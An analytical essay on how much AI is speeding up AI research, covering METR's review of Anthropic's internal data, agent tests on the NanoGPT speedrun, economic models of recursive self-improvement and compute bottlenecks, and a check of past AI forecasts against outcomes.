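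The exponents are guesses, but the formula is useful for comparing different kinds of evidence. If Anthropic's staff were 12 times as productive in October, as they reported in informal polls, Greenblatt's formula implies that the company's research should have been going almost four times as fast. METR measured about half that, so either the staff greatly overestimated their productivity or something other than their own work was holding research back. Overestimation is probably part of the explanation, because open-source developers in a METR trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

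OpenAI surveyed 101 members of its research organisation about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers, for separate choices, were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, researcher uplift is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which gives a research speed-up of 1.3. The compute answer gives a speed-up of 1.2. People may be reluctant to give up their colleagues, and a team that lost its agents for only three months could postpone some work until they returned. Still, this is a better question than asking for a multiplier, because deciding what to give up forces people to think harder.

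Outside estimates from earlier in 2026 were lower still. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up engineering by a factor of 1.6 and AI progress as a whole by about 1.15. Anthropic's own estimates rose over the year. In April it said its acceleration was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. In August it still did not believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, but it had become less confident of this because its models had begun to saturate its most concrete tests, according to Benzinga (2026).

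### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's investigation measured progress in the finished models rather than inferring it from researchers' activity. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

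The main result is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as writing that Anthropic apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

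This result partly reflects unreleased models, including three that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had earlier estimated in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer models. People who see only the products on sale may therefore miss part of an acceleration for several months.

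Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. The pace of research rose by 90%, and 80% of that increase is 72%, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast. METR would not be surprised if the overall pace were actually 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before, in which case the same share would mean AI was making research 1.2 or 2.6 times as fast. AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers rather than working alone, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous research would soon play a larger role.

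Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. According to ETV Bharat, he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic could not, however, change METR's overall conclusions about risk.

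There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding did not simply confirm their own view. METR also criticised its host, Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report from August understated how much progress was accelerating, after comparing it with a private version and other internal data.

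The finding may have consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve and contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised in November that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood under the policy.

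### Did AI cause the doubling?

METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because improvements become harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. To go much faster, a company therefore needs a very large increase in some other input. By Greenblatt's formula, Anthropic would have needed about 3.5 times as many researchers, or 4.7 times as much compute for experiments, on top of its usual growth, to double its pace. Work done by agents is the obvious candidate for an input that grew this much.

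METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. McCandlish later disclosed that most of the year's training runs were modest in size, which is consistent with this. METR also saw figures for staff and experiments, but the public version includes too few of them for readers to rule out faster hiring or more experiments as a partial cause.

The timing is harder to explain, because the index began to rise faster in October 2025, when coding agents were much weaker than they are now. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role then, and thinks AI's contribution has grown since. One could be that Anthropic began to get large gains from reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did (see *Does more training still buy more capability?*). That would raise its models' scores most on tasks with answers a computer can check, and Anthropic's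 index consists largely of such tasks.

METR also says that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20% faster, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.6, and AI's contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.5. But METR says its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

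Other companies' results suggest a smaller acceleration. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the trend since late 2024. That is about 1.2 times as fast, which happens to match the lower of the two figures from OpenAI's staff survey. The comparison is rough, because the two versions of the index differ and an average over more than a year would hide a recent jump. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026.

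AI is probably making research at Anthropic between 1.3 and 2 times as fast. Almost no speed-up would be hard to reconcile with the index, the amount of work researchers now delegate and METR's interpretation of evidence that only it has seen. The speed-up could be threefold or more only if the staff's own estimates were nearly right. The public evidence for OpenAI is weaker and suggests a smaller effect.

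### Agents against a program that people have already improved

Public research problems let outsiders test agents without relying on a company's data. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is a good example because its volunteers do the same kind of work as pretraining researchers. They invented Muon, a training algorithm now used to train several large models.

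In April, METR (2026) classified the 77 records that people and agents had set, which together increased speed 31-fold. Simple changes, such as switching to a faster library, and moderately difficult ones together produced a gain of about 21-fold, and deeper ideas multiplied that gain by only about 1.5. This supports Anthropic's view that most progress comes from routine improvements, at least in a contest whose early entrants could borrow heavily from published research.

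Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person. Like most recent human records, these four didn't involve a deep idea. One agent found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human contestant had missed.

In July METR (2026) used the contest to compare the costs of using agents and people. It proposed an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better investment only below that budget. Interviews with leading contestants suggested that a person needs about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent that stops improving after a 1% gain therefore has an expenditure horizon of around $2,500.

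METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for model use and chips, and up to five days to work. They started from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedup that held up when rechecked. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made the program about 1.5% and 1% faster, as much as one or two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for only 50–60% of that gain, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

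In Anthropic's own test, by contrast, Mythos Preview made a small training program 52 times as fast. The speedup was so much larger mostly because Anthropic's program had plenty of obvious inefficiencies, while NanoGPT contestants had already spent an estimated 1,650 hours removing theirs. An AI company's main training code is probably more like the NanoGPT code, but much of its other code, which researchers write quickly for a single experiment, is more like Anthropic's test program. Agents can therefore save researchers a lot of time while doing little to speed up the most heavily optimised parts of the system.

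The horizon is imprecise. If a person needed only $1,000 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if a person needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. METR's setup was also wasteful, with experiments taking up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Most importantly, the agents worked alone, so the test does not measure a researcher working with an agent, which is how AI contributes most at Anthropic. It shows that autonomous agents of early 2026 barely made progress in this contest, and stronger models have come out since.

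### Are discoveries coming faster?

If AI were speeding up research generally, the world should be making discoveries faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for this speedup in every public data series its authors could find.

The clearest result was for software vulnerabilities. People and agents reported 39 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, between January and early August 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. For the file-transfer program cURL, they reported 36 by late June, up from 9 in 2025. Mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR found this hard to measure. On three occasions, AI had helped solve problems, or parts of problems, from well-known lists on which a couple are usually solved each year. The mathematics findings are already out of date, because Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

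METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the closest of the three areas to AI research. It examined seven series, including NanoGPT, the chess program Stockfish and a commercial program for solving planning problems, and none showed a change comparable to the one in vulnerabilities. METR finds this somewhat puzzling, because researchers had reported improving on the best known results for five optimisation problems with a simple model and very little compute.

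Money may be part of the explanation. Companies have spent heavily on using AI to find vulnerabilities, but few people have a reason to spend thousands of dollars on a faster chess program. AI companies also keep their best methods secret. Anthropic has limited how much its Fable 5 model will help customers develop frontier models, so outsiders may lack the tools its own researchers use.

The companies do publish occasional examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and a computer tests them, made an important piece of Gemini's software 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, so a large gain in one part can produce a small gain overall. The public record is therefore weak evidence against a speed-up inside the companies, but stronger evidence that capable agents do not automatically make a field advance faster.

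### What would settle the size and the cause

To measure the speed-up, several companies could give an outside evaluator the scores of every large model they train, including unreleased ones, with the date each model finished training. The companies should all use the same tests, and some should require human judgement so that gains on easily checked tasks do not dominate. A second year of data from Anthropic would also help. If its pace stays at least twice the old level, chance and a temporary burst of catching up become much less likely explanations.

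Finding out whether AI is a major cause of faster progress requires an experiment. A company could give randomly chosen teams five times the usual agent budget for six months while keeping their staff and experiment compute the same. It would vary the budget because researchers would refuse to give up agents completely, as METR discovered with its developers. Afterwards, engineers would train small models with and without each team's improvements and add up how much compute the improvements save. If the teams with larger budgets saved far more compute than the others, AI would be a major cause of faster progress. If they produced only more code and experiments, most of the activity at AI companies would be worth much less than it appears.

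The order in which companies speed up will provide evidence about the cause, even without an experiment. If AI is the main cause, companies with weaker agents should speed up later, and Anthropic should speed up further with each stronger internal model. If Anthropic was mainly catching up in reinforcement learning, its progress should slow towards the old rate even as its agents keep improving.

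## Would faster research make research faster still?

AI now probably makes research at Anthropic between 1.3 and 2 times as fast. A one-off gain of that size makes every later model arrive sooner, but it does not cause an intelligence explosion. That happens only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

### The feedback condition

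The usual model of this contest comes from the economist Charles Jones, who devised it to explain growth in whole economies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let *A* be software efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much compute to reach the same level of capability, and let *R* be research input. Leaving out a constant,

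growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ sets how much extra research helps. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve software half as fast each time its efficiency doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

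*A*^λ / *A*^β = *A*^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. At exactly 1, software improves at a constant rate. Below 1, progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with one AI researcher who writes a paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. Mathematically, progress becomes infinitely fast after eight months. If the next doubling takes six papers instead, it lasts three months, the one after that lasts four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. The value of *r* is about 1.7 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

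Progress that eventually fizzles can still bring large gains first. If software efficiency were doubling every month when AI took over the research, and *r* were only 0.7, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in the first year before slowing substantially.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research input grew. If efficiency doubled three times while input doubled twice, *r* is about 1.5. Forethought collected Epoch AI's central estimates for several fields:

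| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 3.5 |

The image recognition figure could plausibly be anything from 0.8 to 2.4. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, later obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The language model estimate was the highest, and the only one whose 90% range was entirely above 1.

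These estimates count published papers as the research input, which is a poor measure. The count for language research, for example, leaves out computer vision papers whose ideas benefited language models. It also leaves out compute, which AI companies were using far more of each year, so some of the progress the estimates credit to researchers may have come from bigger experiments and training runs.

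Counting compute as a research input makes a large difference. Ho and Whitfill also estimate that, after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's compute grew by 1.3 a year in natural logarithms, its staff by 0.85 and its software efficiency by 1.1. They give compute about two thirds of the weight in research input and staff the rest. These figures give an *r* of 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input and software efficiency both tripled each year, which gives an *r* of exactly 1. The better measure of input therefore puts *r* very close to the threshold, but the estimates are too uncertain to determine which side it falls on.

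*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the higher, paper-based estimates. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

That date depends on more than *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most models assume it would at most double the speed. Halving both λ and β would leave *r* unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months and require software efficiency to improve about 130,000-fold instead of 360-fold. Efficiency might reach a physical limit first.

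### When experiments need chips

The calculation so far leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt uses rough weights to model research input as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI supplies the labour and compute stays fixed, *R* grows only as *A*^0.55, and progress accelerates only if 0.55 × λ is larger than β. So *r* must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Of the estimates above, only those for language models and SAT solvers are high enough. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two thirds, which means *r* must exceed 3, and they conclude that none of their own estimates does.

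Greenblatt's formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so that extra labour always helps a little even when chips are scarce. At a lower elasticity, labour and compute are more like drivers and lorries, and research input has a ceiling. This table keeps Greenblatt's weights and fixed compute but varies the elasticity:

| Elasticity | 2.8 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
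|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 5.1 | About 380 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 45 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 14 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The first column uses the researcher uplift that Kwa calculated for Anthropic from its code output. At that level the elasticity hardly matters, so today's speed-up provides almost no evidence about which row is right. It would matter much more after full automation. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the paper says this could be off by a factor of ten either way. That would be at least a thousand times the research staff of any AI company. Adding that many researchers would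 make research input 45 times as large at an elasticity of 1, but only about twice as large at 0.5.

The ceiling is very sensitive to small changes in the elasticity. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses an elasticity of about 0.83 and slightly different weights, and finds that even an unlimited number of extremely capable AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. While it lasted, a 30-fold speed-up would still meet most definitions of an intelligence explosion.

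Greenblatt and Lifland argue from intuition in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. If a laboratory with fewer researchers and less time, but the same total compute, would make much less progress, then many fast automated researchers should make much more. This assumes that adding researchers helps as much as removing them hurts. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, reducing labour to a tenth cuts research input to about a sixth, but ten times the labour only doubles it. So people can be right that losing most researchers would be a disaster but wrong to expect a comparable gain from adding more.

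### How growing compute changes each case

Companies keep buying chips, and new chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Kwa calculates that while people supply the labour, tripling compute every year raises research input only about 1.6-fold a year, because compute has a weight of 0.45. Once AI supplies the labour, tripling the chips triples both the labour and the compute for experiments.

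Suppose that *r* is 1 and that software efficiency now triples every year. If AI then took over all the research, the long-run results would be as follows:

| Elasticity | Compute fixed | Compute triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Steady growth | Growth keeps accelerating |
| 1 | Growth slows | Efficiency rises about 11-fold a year |
| 0.5 | Growth slows | Efficiency triples every year, as it does now |

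In the bottom row, automation brings a burst of progress at first, but after that research can't grow faster than the supply of chips. In the middle row, growth settles at about 2.2 times its present rate as long as compute keeps tripling. That would be a very large change, but it is much closer to the mainstream forecast's compounding gains than to an explosion.

More capable AI can also raise economic output, which finances more chips and further research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by the same economists, puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at 13% of tasks.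 But that figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the tasks AI does and those only people can do. The economists consider bottlenecks important, but argue that automating new tasks fast enough could overcome them.

### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage rise in compute per researcher when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per researcher.

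The first estimate, based on 27 yearly observations, was an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that chips are no serious obstacle. The second allowed for the growing size of the best models. If researchers have to test ideas on a nearly full-sized model, the relevant price is that of a large experiment, which has risen faster than wages even as each calculation has become cheaper. This estimate was −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

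Whitfill and Wu find that if the elasticity is below 1, software progress on fixed hardware explodes only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because, if it were true, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate, which takes account of training compute. This leaves no separate information about research compute,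 so the estimate reflects only how staff numbers changed with prices.

The two estimates differ on whether small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. If they do, the first version is closer to the truth. Scaling laws show that some results carry over. But Chan and colleagues point out that the Transformer gives large gains at high compute and relatively small ones at low compute, so a laboratory that ran only small tests could have underrated it. AI could also reduce the need for large experiments by learning to extrapolate from smaller ones than people can.

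### How far today's feedback is from the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each new model adds to research, which avoids the need to know the elasticity. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as growth in AI capabilities that speeds up without any increase in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their calibration, this happens when a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive.

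The threshold comes from multiplying the effects of each step in the loop. Raising research input by 1% eventually raises software efficiency by 1%. The index rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by one, so 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research input by at least another 1%, which works out to about 15% per point.

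They compare this with the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when AI did not clearly help engineers, to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Even if AI now made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as staff estimated, that would be a gain of only 9% per point. METR's estimate that AI speeds up research 1.7-fold would imply about 3% per point, if doubling research input doubles the pace. By this measure, the loop is well short of sustaining itself.

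The threshold is uncertain too. The calibration is based on software efficiency tripling every year, but the paper also cites an estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements combined. With that estimate and the same growth in inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The return from each point is also probably rising. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

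The paper's equations provide another check. Older estimates suggest that one index point makes a given number of AI researchers worth about 15–30% more. The effect on all research is that gain multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Even with a 30% gain, that share would have to reach half before one point added 15% to all research. No company publishes this share, although it may be the best sign of how close the threshold is.

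Several things could end an acceleration after it began. AI may be good at improving only some parts of training, and by Amdahl's law the rest would then limit the overall gain. Some parts have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. New algorithms may help only at larger scale, as much past progress did, so a company would need more chips to benefit much from them. The abilities that speed up AI research may also improve much faster than those most useful to the wider economy.

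Time is another constraint. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and the model cannot start doing research until it is ready. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot run away towards infinity unless the time each generation of AI takes to produce the next quickly shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Companies could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving one model after pretraining, though nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

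Chan and colleagues agree that AI's contribution has not reached the threshold but think newer systems are approaching it. Two researchers who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say in a note for METR that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The estimates so far fit a burst of progress better than an explosion on fixed hardware, because with *r* near 1, even a mild shortage of chips would prevent an explosion.

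### Is judgement the remaining bottleneck?

Choosing experiments better is a way around the shortage of chips. If half as many experiments are wasted, the same chips yield more discoveries. At an elasticity of 0.5, an AI whose choices made each experiment four times as valuable would raise the ceiling from 2.2 to almost 9. But if people still have to make those choices, their time becomes another input that does not grow.

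The best model's score on Anthropic's test of next steps rose from 51% to 64% in about five months, which suggests that AI judgement is improving. With only 129 comparisons, each figure is uncertain by eight or nine points either way. The test also covers only choices within a project, so it gives little evidence of whether models can judge which projects are worth starting.

In the project on supervising a stronger model, Anthropic's agents far outperformed two researchers, partly because the agents put in more hours. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people would work about 80 in a week. An agent-hour cost around $22, so a company could easily afford the extra attempts. The agents also had a score to aim for, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Large experiments are necessary because some methods work only in small tests.

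Models do much worse when they have to judge research without a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models did no better than chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse. The experts may be wrong about which proposals would produce better results, so a model could disagree with them and be right. But the rerun provides no evidence that this kind of judgement improves automatically as models get better at code and mathematics.

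Other evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which models sometimes beat people at predicting which research ideas would succeed, and an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a conference workshop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found weaknesses in the taste and execution of AI systems doing research. Anthropic argues that taste may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. That is possible, but developers can train a model on the results of short experiments much more easily than on whether a two-year research programme was worthwhile.

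### The analogy with mathematics

Jakub Pachocki suggests there could be an avalanche of pretraining advances, and he bases this on the sudden run of mathematical results from OpenAI's models. He argues that pretraining research also has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years.

The mathematics results are strong evidence that AI can have important new ideas, which many sceptics doubted. They also show that an ability can go from nearly useless to extraordinary within one generation of models. But a low success rate is acceptable in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, so failed attempts waste little beyond the thinking time. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems, and it solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%.

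Pretraining ideas also have a clear score, the loss, but each test takes a training run. Testing 4,000 ideas at 1% of the size of a laboratory's main run would use as much compute as 40 full runs. At 0.01%, the tests would use less compute than half of one full run, but many of the results might not hold at full size. Mathematics is therefore a good guide to how fast AI might propose improvements, but a poor one to how fast a company could confirm them. The analogy would be much stronger if models could recognise the best few dozen ideas before anyone ran an experiment.

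Pachocki also doubts that alignment and monitoring work will keep up well enough for companies to permit the full acceleration, so the pace may depend on how much they allow.

### What would settle the question

To measure the elasticity, a company could randomly give research teams different amounts of AI labour and experimental compute. The differences would have to be large, because doubling labour raises research input 1.46-fold at an elasticity of 1 and 1.38-fold at 0.5, and those results are too close to distinguish in a noisy experiment. With ten times the labour, the increases are 3.5-fold and 2.0-fold. A company could give a team ten times as many agents for a trial, though it could not hire ten times as many researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or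 both.

A second experiment would test how well small experiments predict large ones. Over a year, engineers could collect every improvement that worked at 0.01% of full size, including those they would normally discard, and test a random sample at 1% and 10%. If most of the gains survived, compute would be a much weaker bottleneck than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies. Only a few companies have enough chips to run this experiment.

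To estimate *r* better, researchers need records that companies already keep of the compute behind each model and of annual spending on human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers. To measure judgement, they could ask models and people to rank proposals before any work begins, then fund a random selection and compare the rankings with the results. The selection must include proposals that both groups ranked low, because otherwise nobody will find out which good ideas both missed.

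## How well have forecasts of AI progress done?

Many forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, though it is too early to tell whether automated research will lead to an intelligence explosion. Expert panels mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, while forecasters who expected very fast progress were roughly right. Nearly everyone underestimated AI companies' revenue. The large effects on jobs and economic growth that some people expected have not appeared.

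### Benchmarks

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Experts had also given probabilities of 21–44% to the scores that models reached on three language model benchmarks, and superforecasters 7–20%. All four results came from the same burst of progress in language models, so the underestimates are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about all technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula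 that extended current trends, partly because many questions outside AI concerned things that change slowly.

The institute's regular expert panel was also too cautious in late 2025, when it forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming contest problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, had found that the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

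That score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. A commenter on the institute's article noted that earlier models had together solved three of the 15. The panel was also divided, with a quarter of its superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

The panel's next forecast of this kind went out of date even faster. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that Anthropic's Mythos had almost reached that level before the survey closed.

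People who expected rapid progress did better. AI Digest, which recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
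| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |

Some respondents had an advantage. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who came third, predicted in Planned Obsolescence that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. It reached 174 in November. She also forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for that year, but within weeks she considered this much too low and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

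Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of mastering by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. In August she estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). AI systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and Claude had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But she could not tell whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party, and she thought agents were far from able to organise a wedding.

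Mathematics surprised forecasters most. Cotra had given AI about a 20% chance of being able to write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and she considered her forecast beaten "in spirit".

### Research speed

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed. The study defined this as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI were to beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' figure would rise to 18%, while the experts' would hardly change.

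The question is still open and may still be disputed in 2029. The answer may depend on the measure, since the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in late 2024 while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed. The study's definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts judging how much more economically valuable one model is than another.

Ryan Greenblatt more modestly forecast that AI would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. By August he had privately estimated that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. His formula converts this into a research speed-up of 1.7^0.55, or about 1.3. OpenAI's staff survey implied a similar speed-up, but METR estimated one of 1.7 for Anthropic in October. Greenblatt's forecast fits the evidence from OpenAI but was probably too low for Anthropic by the autumn.

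### "AI 2027" against events

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario twice. In February 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, covering about six and a half months of the scenario in ten months. By August its estimate had risen to 70–90%. The table combines results from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and the August update.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened | Result |
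|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly early |
| Agents begin to automate coding | Early 2026 | Early 2026 | Right |
| China's distance behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About six months | About four months on the Epoch index | Roughly right |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Late |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Late |
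| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months | Wrong |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it | Not yet |

The group thinks its biggest error was the scenario's prediction that public concern about AI would rise. The survey the group chose to measure this showed no increase.

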